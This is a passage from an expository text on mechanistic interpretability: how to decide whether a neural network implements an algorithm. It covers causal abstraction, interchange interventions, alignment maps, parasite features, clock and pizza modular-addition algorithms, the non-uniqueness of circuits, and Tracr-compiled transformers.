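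### The rock and the wall

Putnam, who had proposed that pain is a functional state, later rejected the idea. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because light, heat and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. If we call its states over four successive seconds 1, 2, 3 and 4, and define A as "1 or 3" and B as "2 or 4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B.

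The philosopher Oron Shagrir points out that a person and a rock would then have the same functional organisation, which threatens the view that this organisation is what gives the person a mind. John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 2002), which began as a lecture in 1990. He argued that some pattern of moving molecules in the wall has the same structure as the old word processor WordStar, so the wall is running WordStar by the usual textbook definition.

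In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) replied that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation. He requires a system that runs an automaton to behave correctly even from states it never entered and on inputs it never received. Our labels cover only the rock's actual history, so they don't specify what it would have done if it had started in B. Chalmers also requires the system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the program's state. A chip running Euclid's algorithm keeps its two numbers in separate places, and changing either number has the effect we would predict from the algorithm. Our labels for the rock don't identify any such parts.

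Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects that what a system would have done in other circumstances can't affect what it experiences in a particular run. That may be a problem for the theory that running the right program is enough for consciousness, but not for explaining a network's output, since to do that we need to know when the output would have been different.

### Causal models

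Geiger and colleagues make Chalmers's requirement precise by treating both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A **causal model** is a list of variables, each with its possible values and a rule for calculating its value from other variables. An intervention replaces one of the rules with a fixed value. In an **interchange intervention**, also known as activation patching, the fixed value is the one the variable would have on a different input.

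The main example comes from psychology. An experimenter shows a subject two pairs of objects. The objects within each pair are either the same or different, and the subject must judge whether both pairs have the same relation. For a square and a circle followed by a star and a diamond, the answer is yes, because the objects differ within each pair. People and chimpanzees can do this task, but other primates and pigeons have not managed it. Some researchers thought the task required symbols and that neural networks would never learn to do it with unfamiliar objects.

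An obvious algorithm has three steps:

1. Are the first two objects the same?
2. Are the last two objects the same?
3. Are the answers to steps 1 and 2 the same?

As a causal model, this has seven variables: the four objects and the three answers.

### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues give a small network that does the task when each object is either 0 or 1. It has four inputs, two middle layers of four units and one output. The first middle layer computes

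$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,x_2-x_1),$$
$$h_3=\max(0,\,x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\max(0,\,x_4-x_3).$$

If the first two objects are the same, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1. The units $h_3$ and $h_4$ do the same for the other pair. The second middle layer computes

$$k_1=\max(0,\,h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4),\quad k_2=\max(0,\,h_3+h_4-h_1-h_2),$$
$$k_3=\max(0,\,h_1+h_2),\quad k_4=\max(0,\,h_3+h_4),$$

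and the output is

$$y=\max(0,\;k_1+k_2-0.99k_3-0.99k_4).$$

An output of 0 means yes, and anything above 0 means no. If the objects differ in exactly one pair, the sum is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If they differ in both, the sum is −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, which becomes 0. With weights of −1 instead of −0.99, the sum could never be above 0, so the output would always mean yes.

To compare the network with the algorithm, we need an alignment map, which *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines in two parts. The first part sorts the network's variables into separate groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, with an optional group for leftovers. The second part is a rule for each group that converts its values into a value of the matching variable of the algorithm. Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ form the group for step 1, and the rule gives "yes" if they are equal. The group for step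 2 is $h_3$ and $h_4$, with the same rule, and the units $k_1$ to $k_4$ are left over.

The algorithm is a **constructive abstraction** of the network if the two respond in the same way to matching interventions. Let $\tau$ be the function that reads off the algorithm's values from the network's, and let $\omega$ turn an intervention $i$ on the network $L$ into the matching intervention on the algorithm $H$. The condition is that, for every such intervention,

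$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and read off the algorithm's values. On the right, we intervene on the algorithm and run it. This is much like Milner's condition for simulation, but it also covers runs with interventions.

The first two columns below show ordinary runs. In the third, we run the network on (1, 0, 1, 0) but replace $h_3$ and $h_4$ with their values from the run on (1, 0, 1, 1).

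| | Input (1, 0, 1, 0) | Input (1, 0, 1, 1) | First input, with $h_3$ and $h_4$ from the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| $k_1, k_2, k_3, k_4$ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Output $y$ | 0 (yes) | 0.01 (no) | 0.01 (no) |
| Algorithm's answers to steps 1, 2 and 3 | no, no, yes | no, yes, no | no, yes, no |

In the algorithm, the matching intervention changes the answer to step 2 from no to yes. The final answer then becomes no, as it does in the network.

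We can also try an intervention that should make no difference. On the input (1, 0, 0, 1), $h_3$ is 0 and $h_4$ is 1. If we copy these two values into the run on (1, 0, 1, 0), both activations change, but the answer to step 2 is still no and the network's output is still 0.

We have to copy $h_3$ and $h_4$ together. If we copied only $h_4$, both units would be 1, which no input of 0s and 1s can produce. Our rule treats equal units as a yes for step 2, so the final answer should be no. But the network outputs 0, which means yes. The match therefore holds only for combinations of activations that real inputs can produce. It also holds only for objects coded as 0 or 1. For the input (1, 0, 0.001, 0), the objects are different in both pairs, so the answer should be yes, but the output is about 0.008, which means no.

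These interventions can distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers. A rival algorithm could compare the first object with the third, then the second with the fourth, and then compare the two results. When the objects are 0s and 1s, both algorithms output yes exactly when the number of 1s is even, so they agree on all 16 possible inputs. But for the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), every unit in both middle layers is 0. The first and third objects are the same in the first input but different in the second, so no group of these units can hold the result of the rival's first comparison.

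### Variables spread across units

Somebody chose the weights of that network to make it easy to read. In earlier work, Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the same task and could not find groups of units that matched the algorithm's steps, because training tends to spread information across many units.

Suppose that a layer has two units and carries two facts. Let $p$ be 1 if the first two objects are the same and 0 otherwise, and let $q$ do the same for the last two. The activations are

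$$u=0.6p-0.8q,\qquad v=0.8p+0.6q.$$

When both facts are 0, the activations are (0, 0). When both are 1, they are (−0.2, 1.4). Copying $q$ from the second case into the first without changing $p$ should give (−0.8, 0.6). Exchanging whole units can't produce this, because copying $u$ gives (−0.2, 0), copying $v$ gives (0, 1.4), and copying both changes $p$ as well.

The solution is to rotate the activations first. If we plot $u$ and $v$ on a graph and turn the axes through the right angle, one axis lines up with $p$ and the other with $q$:

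$$p=0.6u+0.8v,\qquad q=-0.8u+0.6v.$$

Now we can copy $q$ by itself, which changes (0, 0) to (0, 1), and rotate back to get (−0.8, 0.6). The network then continues from there.

Geiger and colleagues call a change of variables like this a **translation**. It must be one-to-one, with each old state matching exactly one new state, so that no information is lost. In their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. They leave open which kinds of translation to allow.

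### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows in advance which rotation to use, and a layer of a language model can have thousands of units. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and several co-authors developed, finds a rotation by training:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables and a layer of the network. Decide how many of the rotated coordinates will stand for the variable.
2. Run the network on two inputs and rotate the layer's activations for each.
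3. Copy the chosen coordinates from the second input into the first, rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Make the same exchange in the algorithm to find out what the network's output should have been.
5. Adjust the rotation to make that output more likely, without changing the network's own weights. Repeat with other pairs of inputs.

Researchers then test the rotation on pairs they didn't use in training. The **interchange intervention accuracy** is the percentage of exchanges after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues needed only a rotation to find the three-step algorithm in the network they had trained to compare pairs.

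The accuracy is rarely exactly 100%, and it isn't obvious how to treat the exceptions. Suppose a network matches the three-step algorithm except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm with this exception written into step 2 would fit perfectly. But then we could no longer say that the network had made a mistake about the pair, and that mistake may be the best explanation of its wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm can be the better explanation even though, strictly speaking, the network implements the one with the exception.

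### Any network can match any algorithm

A rotation is a very limited kind of translation. It can turn the axes but can't bend or stretch them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without such limits. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, even if it never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
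- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, for each possible output, there are some activations that would lead to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct output for every input.

The proof uses a change of coordinates that makes each new coordinate identify the whole input. This is possible because a real number has unlimited digits, so one number can encode an entire text. Any coordinate can then stand for any of the algorithm's variables, since the input determines the variable's value.

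An interchange intervention mixes a coordinate from one input with coordinates from another. If this mixture never occurs in an ordinary run, we can choose which activations it corresponds to. We can tell from the mixture which inputs it came from, so we run the algorithm ourselves, find the output it would give after the exchange, and pick activations from which the network produces that output.

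This result is stronger than Putnam's because the match holds under interventions and assigns a separate part to each variable. But as with the counter, we have to run the algorithm ourselves to construct the map.

The second assumption is important. The small network above violates it, since (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) produce the same activations, which is why we could rule out the rival algorithm. Rival algorithms are harder to rule out this way in language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly gives different activations for different texts, if its numbers have unlimited precision.

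### Matching a network that has learned nothing

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. To test this, Sutter and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 16 units to compare two pairs of objects, each a list of four numbers, and it was right more than 99% of the time. They then tried to match the network to three algorithms. One was the three-step algorithm. Another worked out whether the first two objects were the same and did the rest in a single step. The last only copied the first object, then did everything else in a single step.

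With rotations, the first two algorithms matched much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones. Sutter and colleagues then used a more flexible kind of map, a neural network whose calculation can run backwards as well as forwards, and the accuracy for the same two algorithms was nearly perfect in all three layers. The drop with rotations therefore may not show where the network does its comparisons. The more flexible maps also gave an accuracy above 80% for an untrained network with random weights.

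Even with the flexible maps, the copying algorithm never did better than about 50%, which is what guessing would give. Sutter and colleagues suspected the maps were too small to learn such a complicated match. When they trained a map on 1,000 exchanges instead of 1.28 million, it reached over 99% on those same 1,000, probably by memorising them.

One experiment tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. It outputs the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA.

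Sutter and colleagues tried this on models with 31 million to 410 million weights, before and after training. With the flexible maps, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100% for untrained models of every size, even though these models can't complete the sentences. After training, the two smallest models still couldn't do the task, but the algorithm could also be matched to them, though less accurately.

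The map had probably learned the task. Each map trained on a million exchanges and controlled half of the coordinates in a layer, so it could learn how to push the model towards the right name. The theorem doesn't predict this result, because it assumes that the network already gives correct outputs. The problem therefore also occurs in practice in cases that the theorem doesn't cover.

Simpler maps were more informative. The model with 410 million weights began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map achieved almost perfect accuracy at every stage, even before training. Less complex maps did so only after the model had trained for longer, and rotations came close to perfect accuracy only when it was fully trained.

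### Should we allow only linear maps?

Sutter and colleagues call the problem of choosing which maps to allow the **non-linear representation dilemma**. A linear map, such as a rotation, calculates each new coordinate by multiplying the old ones by fixed numbers and adding the results. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss an algorithm whose variables the network stores in a more complicated way, but every algorithm fits if we allow every map. Nobody has a principled rule for choosing a limit between the two.

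The same difficulty arose with probes years earlier. A complex probe can memorise the property it is supposed to detect. Researchers suggested several remedies, such as testing whether a probe can learn meaningless labels or measuring its accuracy against its complexity, but none settled the question.

The simplest answer is to allow only linear maps. The next layer of a network begins by multiplying and adding, so it can easily use information that a linear map can extract. The Pythia results also support this restriction, because accuracy with rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. However, Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this into a formal argument, and the rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even the rotations may have learned part of the task.

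We also know of networks that a linear map would misdescribe, such as the small networks Geiger and colleagues cite that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as a magnitude, so the codes for different places are nested like the layers of an onion. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case in which a large language model stores one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly, but this may be partly because most researchers look only for linear representations.

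A more serious difficulty is that linear maps can also find variables that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how. Suppose a language model writes "are" if an internal number $n$ is above 0 and "is" otherwise. It also has a unit $g$ that is −1 if the subject is a man and 1 if it is a woman, but this unit has no outgoing links, so it can't affect anything. For sentences that start "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", $n$ is −0.5 because both subjects are singular, while $g$ is −1 for the first and 1 for the second.

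Now change the variables to the sum $s=g+n$ and the difference $d=g-n$. The man's sentence has $s=-1.5$ and $d=-0.5$, and the woman's has $s=0.5$ and $d=1.5$. If we copy $s$ from the woman's sentence into the man's, we get $s=0.5$ and $d=-0.5$. Converting back gives

$$n=\frac{s-d}{2}=\frac{0.5+0.5}{2}=0.5,$$

so the model writes "are". It looks as if the subject's gender controls the verb, but the unit for gender is connected to nothing. The change of variables itself carried the information from $g$ to $n$.

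The paper calls a false variable like this a parasite feature. A parasite feature requires one direction in the activations that separates the inputs and another, unrelated direction that changes the output. If the inputs separate cleanly enough, a linear map can always join the two directions. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can too.

This happens in real models. In a version of Pythia with a billion weights, the researchers found a linear map that made the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. That explanation is implausible, but they also found a more plausible case in Llama 3.1, Meta's 8-billion-weight model. They looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. Adding 27 + 64 requires a carry and adding 18 + 11 does not, so copying the variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer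 from 91 to 81.

The researchers could not find such a variable with rotations alone. When they also allowed the map to stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates, the interventions worked well, even on sums kept out of training. But when they removed those two coordinates from the model's activations, its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates left it at about 99.1%. The model can evidently add without the coordinates that seemed to control its carrying.

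That is strong evidence but not conclusive, because other parts of a model can sometimes make up for a missing one. The researchers relied mainly on another test, in which they set the activations' two coordinates to many different values and recorded the effect on the output. For a genuine variable, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, ordinary sentences already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. For the false variables, all ordinary inputs lay in a region where the output didn't change. The model may still have a real variable for carrying, stored in a way that this test can't detect.

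### Should the match have to work on new cases?

Another answer is to allow complicated maps but test them on inputs unlike those used to find them. Sutter and colleagues did this with the largest Pythia model in their 2025 experiments. Their main experiment used new sentences for the test but kept the same names. When they used completely different names, the flexible map no longer worked for the untrained model. It still worked perfectly for the trained model, where rotations also did reasonably well. Changing the names therefore exposed the false match without restricting the kind of map.

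The sums in the carrying experiment were also new, but they were the same kind as the training sums, and the false variable passed. A test must therefore change something that the map could have relied on but the algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as the names in the sentences about Juana and Kristi.

Geiger and colleagues prefer this answer to a fixed limit on maps. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even when the map is very complicated, because we can use the map to control the network. But they deny that every true statement of this kind is a good explanation. They illustrate the difference with a circuit that has two internal variables. One records whether the first two objects are the same, and nothing else in the circuit uses it. The other computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step, and the output copies it.

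This circuit never separately computes whether the last two objects are the same. But we can define a new variable for that, which is "yes" whenever the circuit's two internal variables agree. Because this change of variables is one-to-one, the circuit counts as implementing the three-step algorithm. However, intervening on a step of the algorithm can require partly rebuilding the circuit. To set the answer to step 1 to "no", we have to fix the first internal variable at "no" and also replace the second one's rule with "are the last two objects different?".

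Suppose that we now show the system arrows pointing up or down, which it has never seen. If it really has a separate step for comparing the last two objects, it only needs to convert the arrows into a form that this step can use, and the remaining steps will work as before. We have no such reason to expect success from the circuit that does everything at once. Both systems implement the three-step algorithm in the permissive sense, but only for the first does the algorithm help us to predict what will happen with arrows. (Whether algorithms found in real networks make good predictions is a question for experiments.)

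This makes the quality of a match depend on which new cases we care about. Geiger and colleagues accept this because people rarely want to explain a network's behaviour on one fixed list of inputs. A successful test therefore supports a claim only about a certain range of inputs. The network that compares 0s and 1s runs the three-step algorithm on all 16 of its intended inputs, but this doesn't guarantee the right answer for other numbers, as the input (1, 0, 0.001, 0) showed.

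## Do networks with different weights run the same algorithm?

Two chips can run one program with different instructions, and two networks can give the same outputs with different weights. Sometimes the difference is trivial. In the small network that returns the larger of two numbers, one middle unit has incoming weights 1 and −1, the other has 0 and 1, and both outgoing weights are 1. If we swap the two units, the matrix changes but the output doesn't:

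$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}45\\ 30\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}30\\ 15\end{pmatrix},\qquad 30+15=45.$$

We can also keep the original order, double the weights going into the first unit and halve the weight coming out of it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & -2\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}45\\ 30\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}30\\ 30\end{pmatrix},\qquad 0.5\times 30+1\times 30=45.$$

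Mathematicians call such a change a symmetry. The strictest definition in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) requires the output to stay the same for every input. Reordering always meets this condition, so a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Rescaling by any positive factor also meets it here. But *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that rescaling fails for units that use a function like the logistic formula, where doubling the input doesn't double the result.

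Networks related in these ways clearly run the same algorithm, because the alignment map only has to relabel the units or halve an activation. For example, setting the doubled unit to 10 has the same effect as setting the original unit to 5.

Symmetry doesn't relate every pair of networks that perform the same task. The same six weights can also make a network that starts with the first number instead of the second and still returns the larger of two positive numbers. Reordering and rescaling can't turn one network into the other, because they give different outputs for some negative inputs. So when two trained networks perform the same task, we have to look inside them to find out whether they do it in the same way.

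### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have studied this question most closely in modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In general, $a+b$ modulo $n$ is the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by $n$.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers learn to do this. They concluded that the network places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is 1 o'clock. If $w$ is the angle for one hour, each possible answer $c$ gets the score

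$$\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

which is highest for the right answer. The network stores each angle as a pair of coordinates, so to add two angles it has to multiply coordinates together. Its attention heads can do this.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this the clock algorithm and described another, the pizza algorithm, that doesn't need multiplication. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is at 15°. For 4 and 9, which also add up to 1, it is at 195°, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one such line, and the network can use absolute values to identify the line.

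This method has a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The score in the pizza algorithm is

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The right answer therefore scores 0.97 for 12 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, whereas the clock algorithm scores it 1 both times. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

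Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, while others had attention fixed at a constant value, which left the heads unable to multiply. Both types learned the task perfectly, but three measurements suggested that they used different algorithms:

- With fixed attention, the score of the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the two inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. With ordinary attention, it depended on this much less.
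- When the researchers kept only one circle in a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.
- The pizza algorithm implies that a small change to either input's representation should affect the scores in the same way. The similarity between the two effects was 99% with fixed attention and 33% with ordinary attention.

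As the researchers increased the strength of attention from one network to the next, the learned algorithm switched quite sharply from pizza to clock. They concluded that small changes in a network's design can lead it to learn a qualitatively different algorithm.

### A shared plan

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us split a problem about remainders into smaller ones. Suppose we want a number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Because 91 is 7 × 13, the two remainders always identify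 exactly one number in this range.

We can't split 59 like this because it is prime. But instead of grouping numbers with the same remainder, a network can group numbers that are close together on a circle. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks had a circle on which each step of 1 goes 17/59 of the way round. A step of 7 therefore makes two full turns and 1/59 of another, which puts 7 right next to 0. The numbers closest to 0 are 7, 52, 14 and 45. On another circle in the same network, where each step of 1 goes 3/59 of the way round, the numbers closest to 0 are 20, 39, 40 and 19. Only 0 is in both groups.

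The network adds up the scores from its circles. With the clock formula, the right answer gets 1 from each of these two circles, for a total of 2. An answer that is wrong by 7 gets 0.99 from one circle but −0.62 from the other, for a total of 0.38. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for the right answer to score clearly higher than the others grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

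They tested this on both of Zhong and colleagues' types of transformer and on simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers and many training settings. In the first layer, they could describe nearly every neuron's input as a sum of two waves of the same frequency, one depending on $a$ and the other on $b$. When they replaced the neurons with these fitted waves, the networks usually remained accurate. Later layers of the transformers also needed waves that depend on $a+b$. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$, as predicted, except in networks with a single middle layer and no learned representation of the inputs. Those networks used about $n/2$ frequencies, and the researchers don't know why. When $n$ was 66, which isn't prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that pick out exact remainder groups.

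The networks have different weights, and may process a single frequency differently, but share an overall plan. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard search algorithm that programmers can write with different data structures. They place the plan at Marr's computational level, which describes the task. I think it belongs at the algorithmic level, because a network could also do modular addition without this plan, by memorising a table of answers.

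Two networks match more easily when the description is less detailed. Any neuron that responds in waves picks out a group of nearby numbers, so that part of the theory is true almost by definition. The real evidence is that the neurons do respond in waves, with few frequencies, which could have been false. The plan also leaves out some things we might want to explain. Unlike the pizza formula, it doesn't predict which sums will give the right answer a low score.

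Some of the same researchers later argued, in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), that the two types of transformer are alike in finer detail too. They studied all the neurons with the same frequency as a group, in hundreds of networks, and also examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each type. In both, the first layer after attention represented the pairs of inputs as the flat disc of midpoints that the pizza algorithm requires. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that the pure clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. If they are right, the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the final scores are real but don't come from two separate algorithms.

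Networks can also seem more different than they are because of how researchers arrange the data. Earlier studies found that transformers use all frequencies for modular multiplication, which suggested a different algorithm from the one for addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113 and then listed the numbers as powers of 3, so that multiplying them means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3, starting with $3^0$, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their exponents, 2 and 3, and get $3^5$, which is 5. This is correct because 12 leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7.

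None of the transformer's 512 neurons followed a single frequency with the numbers in their usual order, but 496 did in the new order, so the network had turned multiplication into addition. Nguyen found the same mechanism in about 80% of training runs. Reordering the numbers is a choice of alignment map, but this map comes from the mathematics of the task, so it is unlikely to have been fitted to the network to create a match.

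### Comparing networks without interpreting them

It took several years of work to compare networks that only add two numbers. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to tell whether two networks share an algorithm without first finding out what it is. They start from the principle that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this, their method has four steps:

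1. Find the parts of each network that don't affect its performance on the task.
2. Alter those parts to make variants of the network, which should still run the same algorithm.
3. Check whether the network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Similarity here means how well a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other.
4. Repeat this many times, starting from each network in turn.

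If the networks run the same algorithm, a network's own variant should be the closer match only about half the time. If $q$ is the proportion of comparisons in which it is closer, the score is

$$1-|2q-1|.$$

This is 1 when $q$ is a half and 0 when a network is always closer to its own variant.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm got high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The method can therefore also detect partial similarity.

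Sun and Toneva then turned to language models completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. Other researchers had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this, while the Pythia models share a different one. Sun and Toneva's scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to one more than ten times larger. However, two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can't fully explain why.

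The method still requires choosing a level of abstraction. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the alterations used to make the variants determine how detailed the comparison is. If we allowed an alteration that turned the Clock algorithm into the Pizza algorithm, the two would count as the same algorithm. We also can't learn what the shared algorithm is from a high score alone, so someone still has to interpret one of the networks.

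### How many algorithms fit one network?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether one network fits many algorithms, the reverse of asking whether many networks share one. They trained a tiny network, with two middle layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. We can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. For example, we can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or we can check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

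The network was small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logical step such as "and" or "or", and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and searching for places in the network that responded correctly to interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches in total, including some for each algorithm. Any algorithm can match any network if the alignment map is complicated enough, but these maps were simple and only sorted activations into 0s and 1s.

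Larger networks had more explanations. As the middle layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches found by starting with an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit reading. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

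These numbers overstate the disagreement, since Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm as two explanations when it appears in two places. A part of a network that can compute XOR by itself may do something different when the rest of the network is present. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so the tests have little chance of ruling out explanations. When the researchers trained one network on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, but going beyond four tasks did not reduce it significantly further.

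Larger networks seem to have the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits are not unique in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

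### Do we need a single explanation?

Méloux and colleagues discuss two replies. The first is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it lets us predict and control the network. Physicists accept something similar with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. The second is that understanding a network means knowing how it really works, so researchers need stricter tests that leave only one explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, since several were equally simple in these experiments, and it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more unit. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including parts it would otherwise leave out, or to pass several kinds of test.

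I think the first reply is right when the explanations agree about every case we care about. The two ways of finding the larger number are equally good if all the inputs are positive, but not if some might be negative. An explanation that passes the current tests may be one of many that disagree about new inputs, so to count as predicting well, it must also be right in cases where its rivals are wrong. This matters most when people rely on an explanation as evidence about a system. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines this situation and finds that the alternative circuits in its experiments were not functionally interchangeable.

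Stricter tests won't always narrow the candidates to one circuit, because a network may really do the same thing in several places. Zhong and colleagues found networks running several copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a large language model in which several pathways produce the same answer at once, each using a different part of the text. An account of one pathway would be true, but disabling that pathway might not stop the behaviour, because the others could still produce it.

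## Does an extracted algorithm predict a network better than its weights do?

Anyone who has a network's weights can run it and get its output for any input. An extracted algorithm can at best match those outputs, and it may do worse, as the algorithmic description of the small network did for negative inputs. It might still have other advantages, such as needing less calculation, being easier for people to use, or answering questions about new cases that we can't answer just by running the network.

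A full record of the network's calculation is also always available, but it rarely helps anyone understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanations work by compressing what we observe, although compression alone isn't enough. A zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. They also want an explanation's steps to match the network's own. The explanation "Compare the two numbers and copy the larger" fails this requirement for the small network.

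### Networks with known programs

Programmers usually write algorithms in languages designed for ordinary processors, which look nothing like a transformer. RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), which dates from 2021, is a programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. A RASP program starts with two sequences, the tokens of a text and their positions. If each letter is a token, "hello" gives h, e, l, l, o and 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. The version that Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, use has five functions:

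- **Select** compares every position with every other and records which pairs meet a condition, such as having the same letter.
- **Aggregate** averages the values at the selected positions.
- **SelectorWidth** counts the selected positions.
- **Map** applies a function to each item in a sequence.
- **SequenceMap** combines two sequences item by item.

For example, a program can count how often each letter of "hello" occurs by selecting the positions that hold the same letter and counting them, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. In a transformer, attention heads do the selecting and averaging, because they determine which positions to take information from. Other layers work on each position separately, as Map and SequenceMap do.

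The Tracr compiler turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers can therefore test their methods on networks whose algorithm they already know, much as Jonas and Kording did with the 6502.

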